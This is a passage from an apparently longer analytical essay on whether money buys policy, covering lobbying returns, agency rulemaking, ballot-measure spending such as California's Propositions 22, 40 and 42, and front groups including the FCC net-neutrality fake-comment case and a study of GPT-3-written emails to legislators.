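The best-known estimate of the return on lobbying, 22,000 percent, comes from a tax holiday in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, which gave companies a year to bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of the usual 35. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz calculated in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009) that companies lobbying for the holiday gained more than $220 for every dollar they spent. According to a news report that Tax Research UK (2009) reproduced, 93 large companies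 spent $283 million on lobbying and saved more than $62 billion.

Treating the whole saving as a return on lobbying assumes that the holiday would not have happened without the lobbying. The expected return is the value of the policy, multiplied by the change in its probability due to lobbying, divided by the cost of the lobbying. With these totals, the return varies enormously depending on that change in probability.

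| Increase in the holiday's chances due to lobbying | Expected tax saving per dollar spent |
|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | $219 |
| 20 points | $44 |
| 5 points | $11 |
| 0.46 points | $1 |

Nobody knows which row is right. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) describes unusually favourable conditions for the tax holiday. The World Trade Organization had ruled an American subsidy for exporters illegal, and in March 2004 the European Union began imposing tariffs in response. Repealing the subsidy would free about $50 billion, an election was coming, and Congress wanted to use the money for some kind of corporate tax cut. But it didn't have to choose the holiday. Exporters without large foreign profits wanted a tax break for domestic manufacturing, and got one in the same act. More than fifty multinationals formed a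 coalition to get the holiday included, so their lobbying may well have made a substantial difference.

There is also a selection problem, because researchers studied the tax holiday after it had passed. If companies ran ten equally expensive campaigns for equally valuable tax breaks and won only one, their return across all ten would be a tenth of the return on the successful one.

Chen and colleagues estimated that the median firm saved about $32 in tax for each extra dollar of lobbying. Firms with more foreign profit have more reason to lobby, which could produce this relationship even if lobbying had no influence. To address this, they used differences in lobbying spending that they attributed to how conservative each firm's closest ally in Congress was, reasoning that a conservative ally would need less lobbying to support a tax cut. They say they designed their method to give an upper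 bound. Even as an upper bound, the estimate is hard to interpret as a return on influence, because any company with foreign profits could use the tax holiday, even if it had never lobbied. Comparing companies therefore can't show how much lobbying raised the chance that Congress would pass it.

Kang avoids this problem by estimating the odds directly, and finds that lobbying changed an energy policy's chances by an average of 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. The resulting returns of around 140 percent are high by ordinary business standards but far below 22,000 percent. *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (Kang 2015), a summary for the London School of Economics, puts the total value of the policies to the major oil companies at over $400 billion and their lobbying spending at $160 million. Dividing the total value by the spending would give a return of $2,500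 per dollar, whereas Kang's estimate for oil and gas works out at about $2.50.

Such a small effect can still be profitable, as in the coal industry. A policy was worth $802 million to the industry on average, and the main coal companies and associations spent about $292,000 on each policy they lobbied on. If that spending improved their chances by 0.09 percentage points, the expected gain was about $722,000, for an expected profit of about $430,000.

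This raises Tullock's question again, since a business that more than doubles its money should presumably spend more. In Kang's model, it doesn't because returns fall steeply. Doubling the effect takes about eleven times the money, so the coal industry would have to spend $3.2 million to gain about $1.4 million. The first dollars are very profitable, but the next few million would lose money. Kang assumes that groups stop spending when another dollar would no longer pay for itself, so the model offers a consistent explanation but doesn't test it independently. If the explanation is right, modest spending on an enormous stake doesn't count against premise 1. Kang also suspects that the market is less open than the model assumes, and that many firms can't get the access that large energy companies have.

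### Ninety-eight issues

Studies of a single famous law are likely to exaggerate what lobbyists achieve. To get a more typical picture, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, sampled organisations from federal lobbying reports, with the most active ones most likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation which federal issue they had dealt with most recently. The answers gave 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to what Medicaid pays clinical social workers in nursing facilities. The team conducted more than 300 interviews between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

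Policy changed little on most of the issues. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, 60 percent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

A lobbying campaign with almost every advantage can still fail. *Does Money Buy Power* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes an attempt to abolish the 3 percent federal tax on telephone bills, which Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish–American War. Nearly 100 groups, including phone companies and consumer organisations, supported abolition, and nobody organised to defend the tax. The groups had money, public support and a former White House counsel as a lobbyist. The House voted for abolition in May 2000 with only two members against. But Senate leaders had other priorities,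 the bill ran out of time, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that would have covered the lost revenue had gone.

These findings are strong evidence against the idea that rich lobbies simply get what they want, but weaker evidence that money makes no difference. Leech and colleagues found that resources were fairly evenly divided between the two sides of an issue, because poorer citizen groups often had wealthy businesses as allies. When both sides have similar resources, resources can't explain who wins, even if neither side could stop spending without hurting its chances. The overall balance may also hide the influence of a few powerful groups. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) cites the political scientist Martin Gilens's finding that the positions of the most established interest groups help predict which policies Congress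 adopts.

A rule on one firm may divide interests less evenly, since the firm's opponents may have no rich ally. A later study of the 98 issues, *Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying* (2015), found that businesses facing no opposition were much more likely to reach their goals than other unopposed advocates. Unopposed businesses can still lose, as they did on the telephone tax.

The sample also leaves out some of the cases that matter most here. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that it probably undercounts issues that only an agency handles, because the lawyers and engineers who work on small regulatory matters often don't register as lobbyists. A lobbyist who wanted to keep an issue quiet could also have named a different one.

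### The advantage of blocking

The telephone companies lost partly because they needed Congress to act. Baumgartner and colleagues found that one of the best predictors of success was whether a group was defending existing policy. In an earlier paper on the same issues, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) reported that defenders of existing policy also engaged in far fewer activities than challengers.

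A bill has to survive committees, votes in two chambers and a possible presidential veto. If there are five such stages and the bill has an 80 percent chance of passing each, its overall chance is 33 percent. A supporter who wins over one committee chair, making that stage certain, raises the bill's chance to 41 percent, while an opponent who wins over the same chair lowers it to zero. Opponents can also win through delay, and they can raise doubts about a new rule's effects more easily than its supporters can settle them.

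Kang's estimates show the same asymmetry in money. Spending $3 million to oppose a policy that would otherwise certainly pass would lower its chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points. Spending the same amount to support a policy that would otherwise certainly fail would raise its chance by only 0.05 points. Most policies lie between these extremes. The more likely a policy is to pass, the more an opponent's money reduces its chance, and the larger the opponent's advantage over a supporter. By Kang's formula, if a policy has an 8 percent chance of passing, which is about the average, $3 million from an opponent does roughly twice as much as $3 million from a supporter. If the chance is 50 percent, it does about 24 times as much.

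The estimates are uncertain, and Kang notes that the asymmetry can disappear in a model that links spending to outcomes differently. But Meng and Rode's results for the Waxman–Markey climate bill suggest the same asymmetry. Kang's data may also understate the advantage, because they include only formally introduced policies and so miss cases where a company's presence in Washington stops a legislator from introducing a bill.

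For a powerful firm that wants to avoid a new rule, this makes influence cheap and hard to see. The firm needs only one committee chair who already dislikes the bill and could use some help, not a majority or even a public argument. A new industry that few laws cover, such as AI development, starts with this advantage. A company that wants a subsidy, an exemption or the repeal of an existing rule has to get its proposal through every stage. The difficulty of passing new rules can therefore also protect rules already in force.

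A bill that the firm opposed may still have died for other reasons. In Kang's data, 72 percent of policies never reached the floor of either chamber. None of the 78 policies that the industry's main coalitions ignored became law, while about 14 percent of those with lobbying on both sides did. The contested policies passed more often because groups lobby on policies that have a chance. Better evidence of a successful block would be a bill that stalled after clearing several stages with broad support, especially if similar bills without a powerful opponent passed.

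### Rules that agencies write

A company that loses in Congress gets another chance, because statutes usually leave the details to an agency. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and must respond to the significant ones before it issues the final rule. Few voters follow this process, and writing a useful comment on, say, a chemical exposure limit takes expertise that most people don't have.

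In a 2006 article on bias towards business, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit business commenters but not others. This is consistent with capture, but also with businesses knowing more about how a rule will work and sending more useful comments.

Firms can also reach agencies through Congress. A legislator may write to an agency about a rule, implying that ignoring the letter could lead to hearings or other sanctions. It is puzzling that legislators do this, since it takes time and they have little incentive. Hall and Miler apply the subsidy account here, arguing that lobbyists make intervening easier by helping legislators who already share their view of the rule. The agency may then see the letter as an elected official's independent concern, even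 though a company's lobbyist did much of the work behind it.

Charitable giving is even harder to trace. In 2020 Bertrand, Bombardini, Trebbi and the economist Raymond Fisman published a study of the charitable foundations of large American companies. A foundation tended to give more in a House member's district when the member joined committees that mattered to the company, much as the company's PAC gave more to the member directly. Grants to a local hospital or museum help the member by pleasing constituents. The economists estimated that about 6 percent of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated, which was about two and a half times what the companies gave through PACs. Because the law treats these grants as charity, they don't appear in lobbying reports and taxpayers help to pay for them. The study doesn't establish that the grants changed what any legislator did.

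Grants may also influence what agencies hear. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand et al., 2021) matched corporate grants to comments on federal rules between 2003 and 2015. Shortly after receiving a company's grant, a non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were closer in content to the company's than other non-profits' comments were. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final version was more similar to the company's comment.

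Companies give to organisations that already share their views, so some of this resemblance would exist without the grants. That does not fully explain the timing, though a grant could pay for a sincere charity to say what it already thought. The link to the agency's final text is less certain, because a company might mobilise its grantees on the rules where it has a good case.

These comments come from real organisations and may be entirely honest, unlike fake comments sent in the names of people who never wrote them, but they could still mislead a regulator. An official who reads a company's objection to a rule written for that company will allow for its self-interest, but the same objection from a children's charity that the company funds looks like independent support. The official could allow for the charity's interest too if the comment mentioned the grant, but federal law doesn't generally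 require commenters to disclose who funds them.

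## Advertising and ballot measures: when money moves voters

When a rule goes to a public vote, the person or firm it affects has to persuade voters instead of legislators. Since the *Bellotti* ruling of 1978, companies have been able to spend as much as they like to do so. The effect of their advertising depends heavily on what voters already know.

### Party labels and prior knowledge

Most voters in a general election can choose a candidate by party label. From the label they can predict roughly how the candidate will vote on taxes, abortion and guns, and fewer people than in the past hold views that conflict with their party's. By election day they have also had weeks of news coverage, so they rarely learn anything they want to know from another leaflet. A ballot measure usually has no party label, and it may concern something most voters have never thought about, such as who can set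 up a municipal power company. Much of what they know about it may come from an advertisement.

Kalla and Broockman (2017) argue in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* that such contact persuades very few voters, and they test this with 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. In most of the experiments, a campaign contacted randomly chosen voters and left others alone. Contact in the last two months before a general election persuaded about one voter in 800 by their best estimate, and one in 175 by their most optimistic. Contact many months earlier often changed minds, but the effect had faded by election day.

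Contacting voters moved the vote on ballot measures by an average of 3.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 5.0. That average is less reliable than it looks because 12 of the 23 estimates behind it come from a single mail campaign in Oregon. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and doorstep conversations, so they are weaker evidence about television ads.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's *The small effects of political advertising are small* tested 49 television advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. Each week, the study randomly assigned people to watch either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The effects were about as small in the primaries,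 where candidates share a party label, as in the general election. This is some evidence against the idea that party labels stop advertising from working, although Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton were famous long before the primaries began, which could also explain the small effects.

Less famous candidates offer a better test. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) covers more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. One of its methods compares neighbouring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. These counties tend to have similar voters but see different numbers of advertisements. The ranges below come from this method and from a comparison of all counties.

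| Office | Gain in vote share from 100 more ads than the opponent |
|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 points |
| Senate | 0.04–0.06 points |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 points |
| House | 0.08–0.09 points |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 points |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 points |

An advantage of 500 advertisements would gain a candidate for state treasurer about 1.7 points and a candidate for president about 0.1. Voters know less about candidates for treasurer, which helps explain the gap. Party labels can't fully explain it, because candidates for both offices have them. Sides and colleagues also found little sign that advertising changed which party's supporters turned out, so it seems to work mainly by persuading people who were going to vote anyway.

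In most candidate races, the two sides tend to match each other's advertising, so neither gains much of an advantage. Advertising may be less evenly matched when a ballot measure is aimed at one rich opponent. A large budget also lets a campaign test many advertisements and broadcast only the best. Hewitt et al. (2024) found that it is hard to predict which advertisements will persuade people, and that testing mainly benefits campaigns with enough money to run the most persuasive ones widely.

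### Why raw spending totals mislead

For a long time, most research suggested that money could help defeat a ballot measure but not pass one. Stratmann (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Money in Ballot Measure Campaigns*, quotes an earlier conclusion that supporters' money was "largely wasted".

Campaigns spend more when they are afraid of losing, so comparing spending with results can mislead. Suppose one measure starts with 60 percent support, so its backers spend $2 million and win easily. Another starts with 45 percent, and its backers spend $40 million to bring it up to 49. Someone comparing the two might conclude that the $40 million did nothing because the measure lost, when the money raised support by four points. The same bias can hide the effect of opposition money if opponents spend most against popular measures. If they instead spend most against measures they can beat, their money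 will look more effective than it is.

One way around this problem is to compare votes on the same measure in different places. Stratmann (2006) did this for television advertising on California measures from 2000 to 2004, controlling for each measure's overall popularity and how each area tended to vote. Advertising by both sides had a substantial effect, and supporters' advertising was at least as effective as opponents'. However, campaigns may have advertised most where they expected to gain ground, which would exaggerate the estimated effect.

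In *Financing Direct Democracy*, De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2010) used instrumental variables to study California ballot measures from 1976 to 2004. These variables are factors that affect how much a side spends but have no other connection with how popular the measure is. If votes vary with the part of spending that such factors explain, the spending is probably the cause. They found that spending by each side strongly helped that side, and early polls on some of the measures gave the same result. The method depends on the assumption that the instruments affect votes through spending alone, which researchers can't fully check.

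A randomised experiment doesn't need that assumption. In 2008 a political committee called Defend Oregon planned to mail ballot guides to most households in the state, recommending a vote on each of 12 measures. For *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (2012), Rogers and Middleton persuaded the committee to leave out some precincts at random. The experiment covered about 18 percent of Oregon's electorate. In it, 500 precincts received the guides and 200 did not.

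The guides shifted the margin between yes and no by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on ten of the measures, always in the direction the committee wanted. Turnout didn't change. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so a five-point shift means about 2.5 percent of voters switched. The other two measures had almost no organised opposition, and only a fifth of the targeted households received a guide that mentioned them.

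Two measures lost by about one and two points. The guides had moved the margin by five or six points in the experiment, so both measures would probably have passed without the mailing. One would have set minimum prison sentences for certain crimes, and the other would have penalised the use of some funds for political purposes.

The guide was also cheap, at $1.84 for each vote added to the margin on each measure, according to Rogers and Middleton. That figure spreads the cost of one mailing over 12 measures, which a company worried about a single measure couldn't do. If a guide to one measure worked equally well, the company would pay about $22 for each vote added to the margin, or $44 for each voter who switched. By comparison, Sides and colleagues estimate that television advertising costs about $125 per vote in a race for governor and $365 in a presidential race.

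Oregon was probably a favourable setting because everyone there votes by post, so people could fill in their ballots with the guide beside them. The guides also looked helpful. About half the targeted households, those Defend Oregon predicted to be moderate, got a version designed to appear especially even-handed, while conservative households got one about government waste and taxes. Seven donors had supplied 80 percent of the committee's budget, so the experiment is good evidence that a few rich donors can change the result of a public vote. It is weaker evidence about the effect of hundreds of millions of dollars in television advertising.

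Extending a trend from smaller campaigns is a poor way to estimate the effect of very large opposition spending. Washington University in St. Louis' *Health-related ballot measures more likely to pass* describes a study of 448 state measures from 2010 to 2024, in which each extra $1 million of opposition spending was associated with 8 to 10 percent lower odds of passing. If that relationship held at any level of spending, $100 million of opposition would cut a measure's odds by a factor of at least 4,000. But in 2026 a proposed California tax got 47 percent of the vote despite far more than $100 million in opposition spending.

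### Uber, Lyft and Proposition 22

In 2019 California passed AB 5, a law that would have classified many ride-hailing and delivery drivers as employees, with rights to overtime and sick pay. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies wrote a ballot measure, Proposition 22, to keep drivers as independent contractors with a smaller set of benefits. They spent about $200 million on it, roughly ten times what the unions and other opponents raised.

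In September 2020 a poll by the Institute of Governmental Studies at Berkeley found 39 percent of likely voters in favour, 36 percent against and 25 percent undecided. In November nearly 59 percent voted yes. Many voters had been undecided and one side advertised heavily, so the research would lead us to expect money to matter in this contest.

The measure might also have passed for other reasons. Many Californians liked the services, and some drivers wanted to remain contractors. That summer Uber and Lyft had also threatened to suspend rides in the state if the courts made them treat drivers as employees. Voters had good reason to take this warning into account, but the companies that issued it would also decide whether it came true.

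California's Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024, and its text allows the legislature to amend it only by a seven-eighths vote. Companies that had lost in the legislature thus used a public vote to make their preferred rule nearly impossible for the legislature to change.

### The billionaire tax and the ban that followed

Proposition 40, on the ballot in November 2026, would have charged California's billionaires a one-time tax of 5 percent of their net worth. A health workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, sponsored it to replace lost federal health funding. The nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that it could raise tens of billions of dollars. The tax would have applied to about 200 people rather than a single person or firm, but the group was small enough to organise easily.

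Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave about $102 million to Building a Better California, the main committee against the tax. Fortune estimated that the tax would cost him about $13 billion. If that is right, his contribution was financially worthwhile if it lowered the tax's chances of passing by at least 0.8 percentage points. Brin supplied nearly a third of the committee's money, although every other billionaire benefited too. Olson's argument predicts this behavior from a member of a small group who has a very large stake.

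According to *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* (Hong, 2026), wealthy opponents of the tax put in $378.4 million, while supporters raised $33.5 million. The larger figure includes money for two rival measures, Propositions 41 and 42, so it overstates what opponents spent attacking the tax directly. But the rival measures were part of the same campaign. Even if the tax had passed, either measure could have cancelled it by passing with more votes.

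Support for the tax fell during the autumn. Main Street Independent's *PPIC poll shows 52% of likely voters opposing Proposition 40* (2026) reports two polls by the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), and Political Wire's *Voters Back a Billionaire Tax, but Falls Short of Majority* (2026) reports an NBC poll taken between them.

| Poll or vote | For the tax | Against |
|---|---|---|
| PPIC, early September | 52% | 46% |
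| NBC, late September | 48% | 38% |
| PPIC, mid-October | 46% | 52% |
| Vote, when the Associated Press called it | 47.2% | 52.8% |

If 2.8 percent of voters had switched from no to yes, the result would have been a tie. That is slightly less than the average effect in the ballot experiments, so the money could easily have decided the outcome. But those experiments compared voters who heard from one campaign with voters who didn't, whereas almost everyone in California heard from both sides. The September poll was also taken after the spending had begun. Tech billionaires had already put $120 million into defeating the tax by July, according to *California rejects billionaire tax after Brin spends $102m to stop it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

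Support for ballot measures often falls as the vote approaches, because people who are unsure tend to vote no. In the NBC poll, 14 percent were undecided, and the result is about what we'd expect if nearly all of them voted no. *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes* (Walters, 2026) points to California voters' long record of rejecting tax rises.

Many people who weren't billionaires also opposed the tax. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had long been against state wealth taxes, argued that it would drive away rich residents and their businesses, and said he would support a national tax instead. San Francisco's Democratic committee voted 17 to 4 against the state measure, although the state party supported it. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association joined the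 opposition. The tax would have raised money for health care, but both groups worried about how the state would divide it and what would happen to the budget if rich taxpayers left.

Voters' own interests don't explain the result very well. Roughly six in ten voters with household incomes of $100,000 or more opposed the tax, but so did about half of those with lower incomes, and hardly any of them could ever have owed it. Age made a bigger difference. Most voters under 30 supported the tax, while about seven in ten aged 65 and over opposed it.

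The money probably reduced support for the tax. The vote was so close that a modest effect would have been enough to change the outcome, but we can't tell whether it did. A researcher could learn more by applying Stratmann's method to the 2026 campaign, comparing parts of California that saw more advertising with parts that saw less.

Proposition 42 is a clearer case. It amends the state constitution to ban new state taxes on personal property, including shares, business interests and intellectual property, and to block most retroactive taxes. It passed after a longer count. Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026) reports that the Associated Press called it on 13 November, when it led by 2.6 points with about 96 percent of votes counted. Proposition 41 failed.

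A switch by 1.3 percent of voters would have erased that lead. More importantly, billionaires put Proposition 42 on the ballot to counter the tax, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). Without that effort, voters would have had no such measure to approve, whatever the advertising did. The campaign began as a defence of existing policy but left large fortunes with more legal protection than before.

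### Expensive failures

Heavy spending failed to pass California's Proposition 16 in June 2010. The measure would have required local governments to win a two-thirds vote before starting or expanding a public power service. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility that serves most of northern California, could have lost customers to such services and spent about $46 million supporting the measure. Opponents spent about $100,000, and about 53 percent of voters rejected it.

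PG&E had a larger spending advantage than Uber or the billionaires, but it was asking voters, many of them its own customers, to approve a change that mostly benefited one company. Opposition was strongest in PG&E's own territory, while much of southern California, where other utilities operate, voted yes. We'd expect this if advertising works best on people who know little about the subject. Being the main beneficiary also hurt PG&E, because opponents could make the simple argument that it was paying for a law to protect itself from competition.

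In 2024 the cannabis company Trulieve supplied most of the money for the campaign to pass Florida's Amendment 3, which would have legalised recreational marijuana. Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure campaign finance, 2024* lists $153.8 million in support and $33.6 million against. The opposition total leaves out advertisements that state agencies ran about the dangers of marijuana. Governor Ron DeSantis also campaigned against the measure. It failed with about 56 percent of the vote, short of the unusually high 60 percent that Florida requires for a constitutional amendment. The defeat is a poor example of money failing to persuade people, because Trulieve's spending may have won over many voters.

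According to Ballotpedia's figures, the better-funded side won seven of the ten most expensive state ballot measures of 2024. The three better-funded sides that lost were all trying to pass a measure, two of them in Florida. Opponents had more money in three other contests, and the measure failed each time. Ten measures are too few to establish a pattern, but the results resemble lobbying, where defenders of existing policy have an advantage. The Moroun family, owners of a private bridge in Detroit, faced the same difficulty in changing policy when they lost an expensive campaign to pass a Michigan ballot measure in 2012.

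Another powerful industry did badly in the local votes on data centres in November 2026. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict data centres, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. According to the news site Capital B, its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. We can't treat these results as a test of advertising without knowing what each side spent in each town, but they do suggest a limit to Olson's argument. People who live near a proposed data centre expect to bear much of the harm themselves, through noise, water use or higher electricity bills, and can easily find neighbours who feel the same. A company may therefore find it harder to win a vote in a town than in a state of 39 million people, where few voters have a personal stake in the result.

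### Whether persuading voters can be capture

On one view, premise 3, that money moves policy away from what the public would otherwise have chosen, can't apply to a ballot measure, because the public did the choosing. A voter who changes her mind after seeing an advertisement votes for what she now wants, whereas a legislator who gives in to a super PAC's threat may vote for something that neither she nor her constituents want. The voter also owes the sponsor nothing, votes in secret and can ignore the advertisement. Rejecting this view seems to mean that someone else should decide which of the voters' opinions are really their own.

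This objection is serious, and it rules out some common arguments. The 52 percent support for the billionaire tax among likely voters in September was not necessarily the public's true opinion. Some of those supporters had probably given the tax little thought, and may later have heard a good argument against it. Anyone who treats every shift towards the side with more money as manipulation would also have to explain why a shift the other way shows better judgment.

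But premise 3 compares the actual vote with the vote people would have cast if they had understood the facts at least as well as they did. A campaign can move people further from that vote in two ways.

Money can sway voters through the volume of advertising it buys, because voters tend to learn the arguments they hear most often. The studies of California and Oregon found that spending by supporters and spending by opponents both work, so a better-funded Yes campaign would probably have won back some votes on Proposition 40. But supporters of the tax had $33.5 million and the help of Senator Bernie Sanders, who held rallies across the state. California also sends voters an official guide with arguments from both sides. Most people could therefore have learned the case for the tax, and after that, more repetition by opponents may not have mattered much. Unequal spending is more worrying on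 a subject that gets little news coverage, where advertising may be all that most voters see.

Advertisements can also mislead voters without saying anything false. A police officers' association that donated to the Proposition 42 campaign said the measure "permanently protects pensions, 401(k)s, IRAs and other personal savings from new taxes". That may be true, but it suggests that ordinary savings were in danger. Critics replied that Proposition 40 would have taxed retirement savings only in billionaires' accounts worth more than $10 million (Wallace, 2026, *Sergey Brin's $102 million helped sink California's billionaire tax*).

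The campaign for Proposition 22 promised drivers at least 120 percent of the minimum wage, but the guarantee covered only the time between accepting a trip and completing it. Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich, two labour researchers at Berkeley, estimated that it came to $5.64 an hour after waiting time and expenses, which the companies disputed. Explaining what is wrong with a promise like this takes longer than making it, which further disadvantages the side with less money.

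The warning that billionaires would leave California is harder to judge. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that departures over the tax would cost the state less than $1 billion a year. At that rate, losing $20 billion, the low end of "tens of billions," would take more than 20 years. Opponents could reasonably reply that the estimate might be too low, or that future founders would also stay away. Voters who were convinced may have been too pessimistic, but they weren't necessarily deceived. Supporters also simplified, as campaigns generally do.

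A public vote can be the product of capture, but a large spending gap and a change in the polls aren't enough to show it. We'd also need evidence that better-informed voters would have decided differently. Researchers could look for it by giving a random sample of voters equal time with the best arguments from each side, letting them question independent experts, and comparing their votes with the actual result. The case for capture would be much stronger if a clear majority of the sample had supported the billionaire tax. If they had rejected it, Brin would have spent $102 million on roughly the outcome that careful voters would have chosen anyway.

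On present evidence, Proposition 42 is a more plausible example than the defeat of Proposition 40. Its beneficiaries put it on the ballot, its supporters sold it partly as protection against a threat that most savers didn't face, and it passed very narrowly. It also binds people who never saw the campaign. The union behind the billionaire tax says it will put a tax back on the ballot in 2028 if the state doesn't protect patients' health care, but it would now also have to overcome a constitutional ban.

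## Front groups, organised messages and persuasion by AI

Anyone who saw an advertisement against California's billionaire tax could find out who had paid for it. When voters write to officials, a company may have paid for the campaign that prompted their letters, but officials rarely ask. They treat the letters as evidence of public opinion, so the letters are most useful to a company that people would distrust if it spoke for itself.

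In a real grassroots campaign, people who care about an issue organise themselves and decide what to ask for. In a recruited campaign, a sponsor pays to find sympathetic people and gives them a script or a button to press. These people may believe what they say, but most would have stayed silent without the sponsor. In a fabricated campaign, the supporters don't exist or never agreed to take part. A front group, which presents a sponsor's message as if it came from independent citizens or experts, can run either a recruited or a fabricated campaign.

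### Hired supporters and hidden sponsors

Recruiting supporters is an established business. In *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), the sociologist Edward Walker studied the consultants who do this for clients that include Fortune 500 companies facing regulation or protest. Walker argues that their campaigns succeed for much the same reasons as ordinary ones, such as money, allies in office and a well-made argument, and that deceptive campaigns often fail. The claim about deception is hard to check because a successful deception may never come to light. In an article on a business-funded coalition against a soda tax, Walker writes that consultants target people who are likely to respond. These people tend to be educated, partisan and already active, so the campaigns make political participation more unequal even when everyone involved is sincere.

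Organised messages can change votes. For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for constituents to contact randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The contact raised a legislator's chance of supporting the bill by about 12 percentage points. An anti-bullying bill has few opponents, so the effect would probably be smaller on a rule that a large company was fighting. Still, the result explains why a company would want constituents to contact legislators on its behalf.

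Knowing the sponsor helps people judge a message. When Californians voted on five competing car insurance measures in 1988, the political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed voters leaving the polls. Those who knew little about the measures but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like well-informed voters, while those who knew neither did not. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) tested election advertisements and found that attacks from unknown groups were more effective than attacks from candidates, but that telling viewers about a group's donors reduced this advantage.

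Exposing a front group can also hurt groups that did nothing wrong. In survey experiments for *Poisoning the Well* (2023), Walker and Andrew Le found that people trusted other advocacy groups less after learning that one was a front. A company caught using a front group may therefore still weaken the organisations that oppose it.

### Eighteen million fake comments

The largest known fabrication concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all content equally. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules and received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office investigated and found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

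| Source of the fake comments | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | For repeal | over 8.5m |
| One 19-year-old in California | Against repeal | over 7.7m |
| Unidentified source | Against repeal | over 1.6m |

The industry's comments came from Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast. It spent $4.2 million, or about 49 cents a comment. Internal documents show that the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. They hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC’s Net Neutrality* (2021) explains that these companies were supposed to attract real supporters with gift cards and sweepstakes, but nearly all made up the responses and attached names and addresses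 they already held. One used details from a data breach. The campaign also sent Congress half a million fake letters.

The campaign went from recruiting commenters to fabricating comments, apparently without the sponsors' direct knowledge. Investigators found that the organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role. They found no proof that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, and concluded that the companies had not broken New York law. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. Another three settled in 2023 for about $615,000 in total, based on the amounts in Insurance Journal (2023). One of those three had also fabricated more than half a million responses in other campaigns between 2017 and 2019. A sponsor that leaves the details to contractors can benefit from fraud while the contractors bear most of the legal risk.

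The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome. Pai had voted against the rules in 2015 and had a majority for repealing them, and slightly more of the fakes opposed repeal than supported it. But they made it much harder to learn what the public thought. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, set aside the form letters and duplicates and found that 99.7 percent of the roughly 800,000 remaining comments opposed repeal. People who write their own comments to the FCC aren't typical of the public, but their comments are better evidence of public opinion than the raw totals, which suggested an even split.

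Farrell and Schneier pointed out in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021) that investigators caught this fraud partly because it was crude. They warned that AI would soon produce millions of comments that each read like a different person's work. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could tell the difference. They sent more than 7,000 American state legislators about 32,000 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The reply rate for the AI's emails was less than two percentage points lower than for the students'. This suggests that most offices thought the AI's emails were real, though it doesn't show that the emails changed any votes. Current models write far better than GPT-3.

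### Companies that mobilise their own users

A company with a popular app can ask its customers directly to contact officials, without using lead generators. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to limit the growth of Uber and similar services while the city studied traffic. Through a new "de Blasio" option in its app, Uber showed customers the long waits it predicted under the cap and invited them to email the mayor and City Council. It also ran television advertisements. The city dropped the cap that July.

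Uber had other help, including from Governor Andrew Cuomo, so the app may not have been what delayed the cap. The public may not have lost much from the delay either, since the city's study found that ride-hailing was not the main cause of the worsening traffic. But Uber's campaign gave it three more years to grow, and the case for a cap became stronger in that time. The number of for-hire vehicles in the city rose from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000 in 2018, and the council then froze most new licences.

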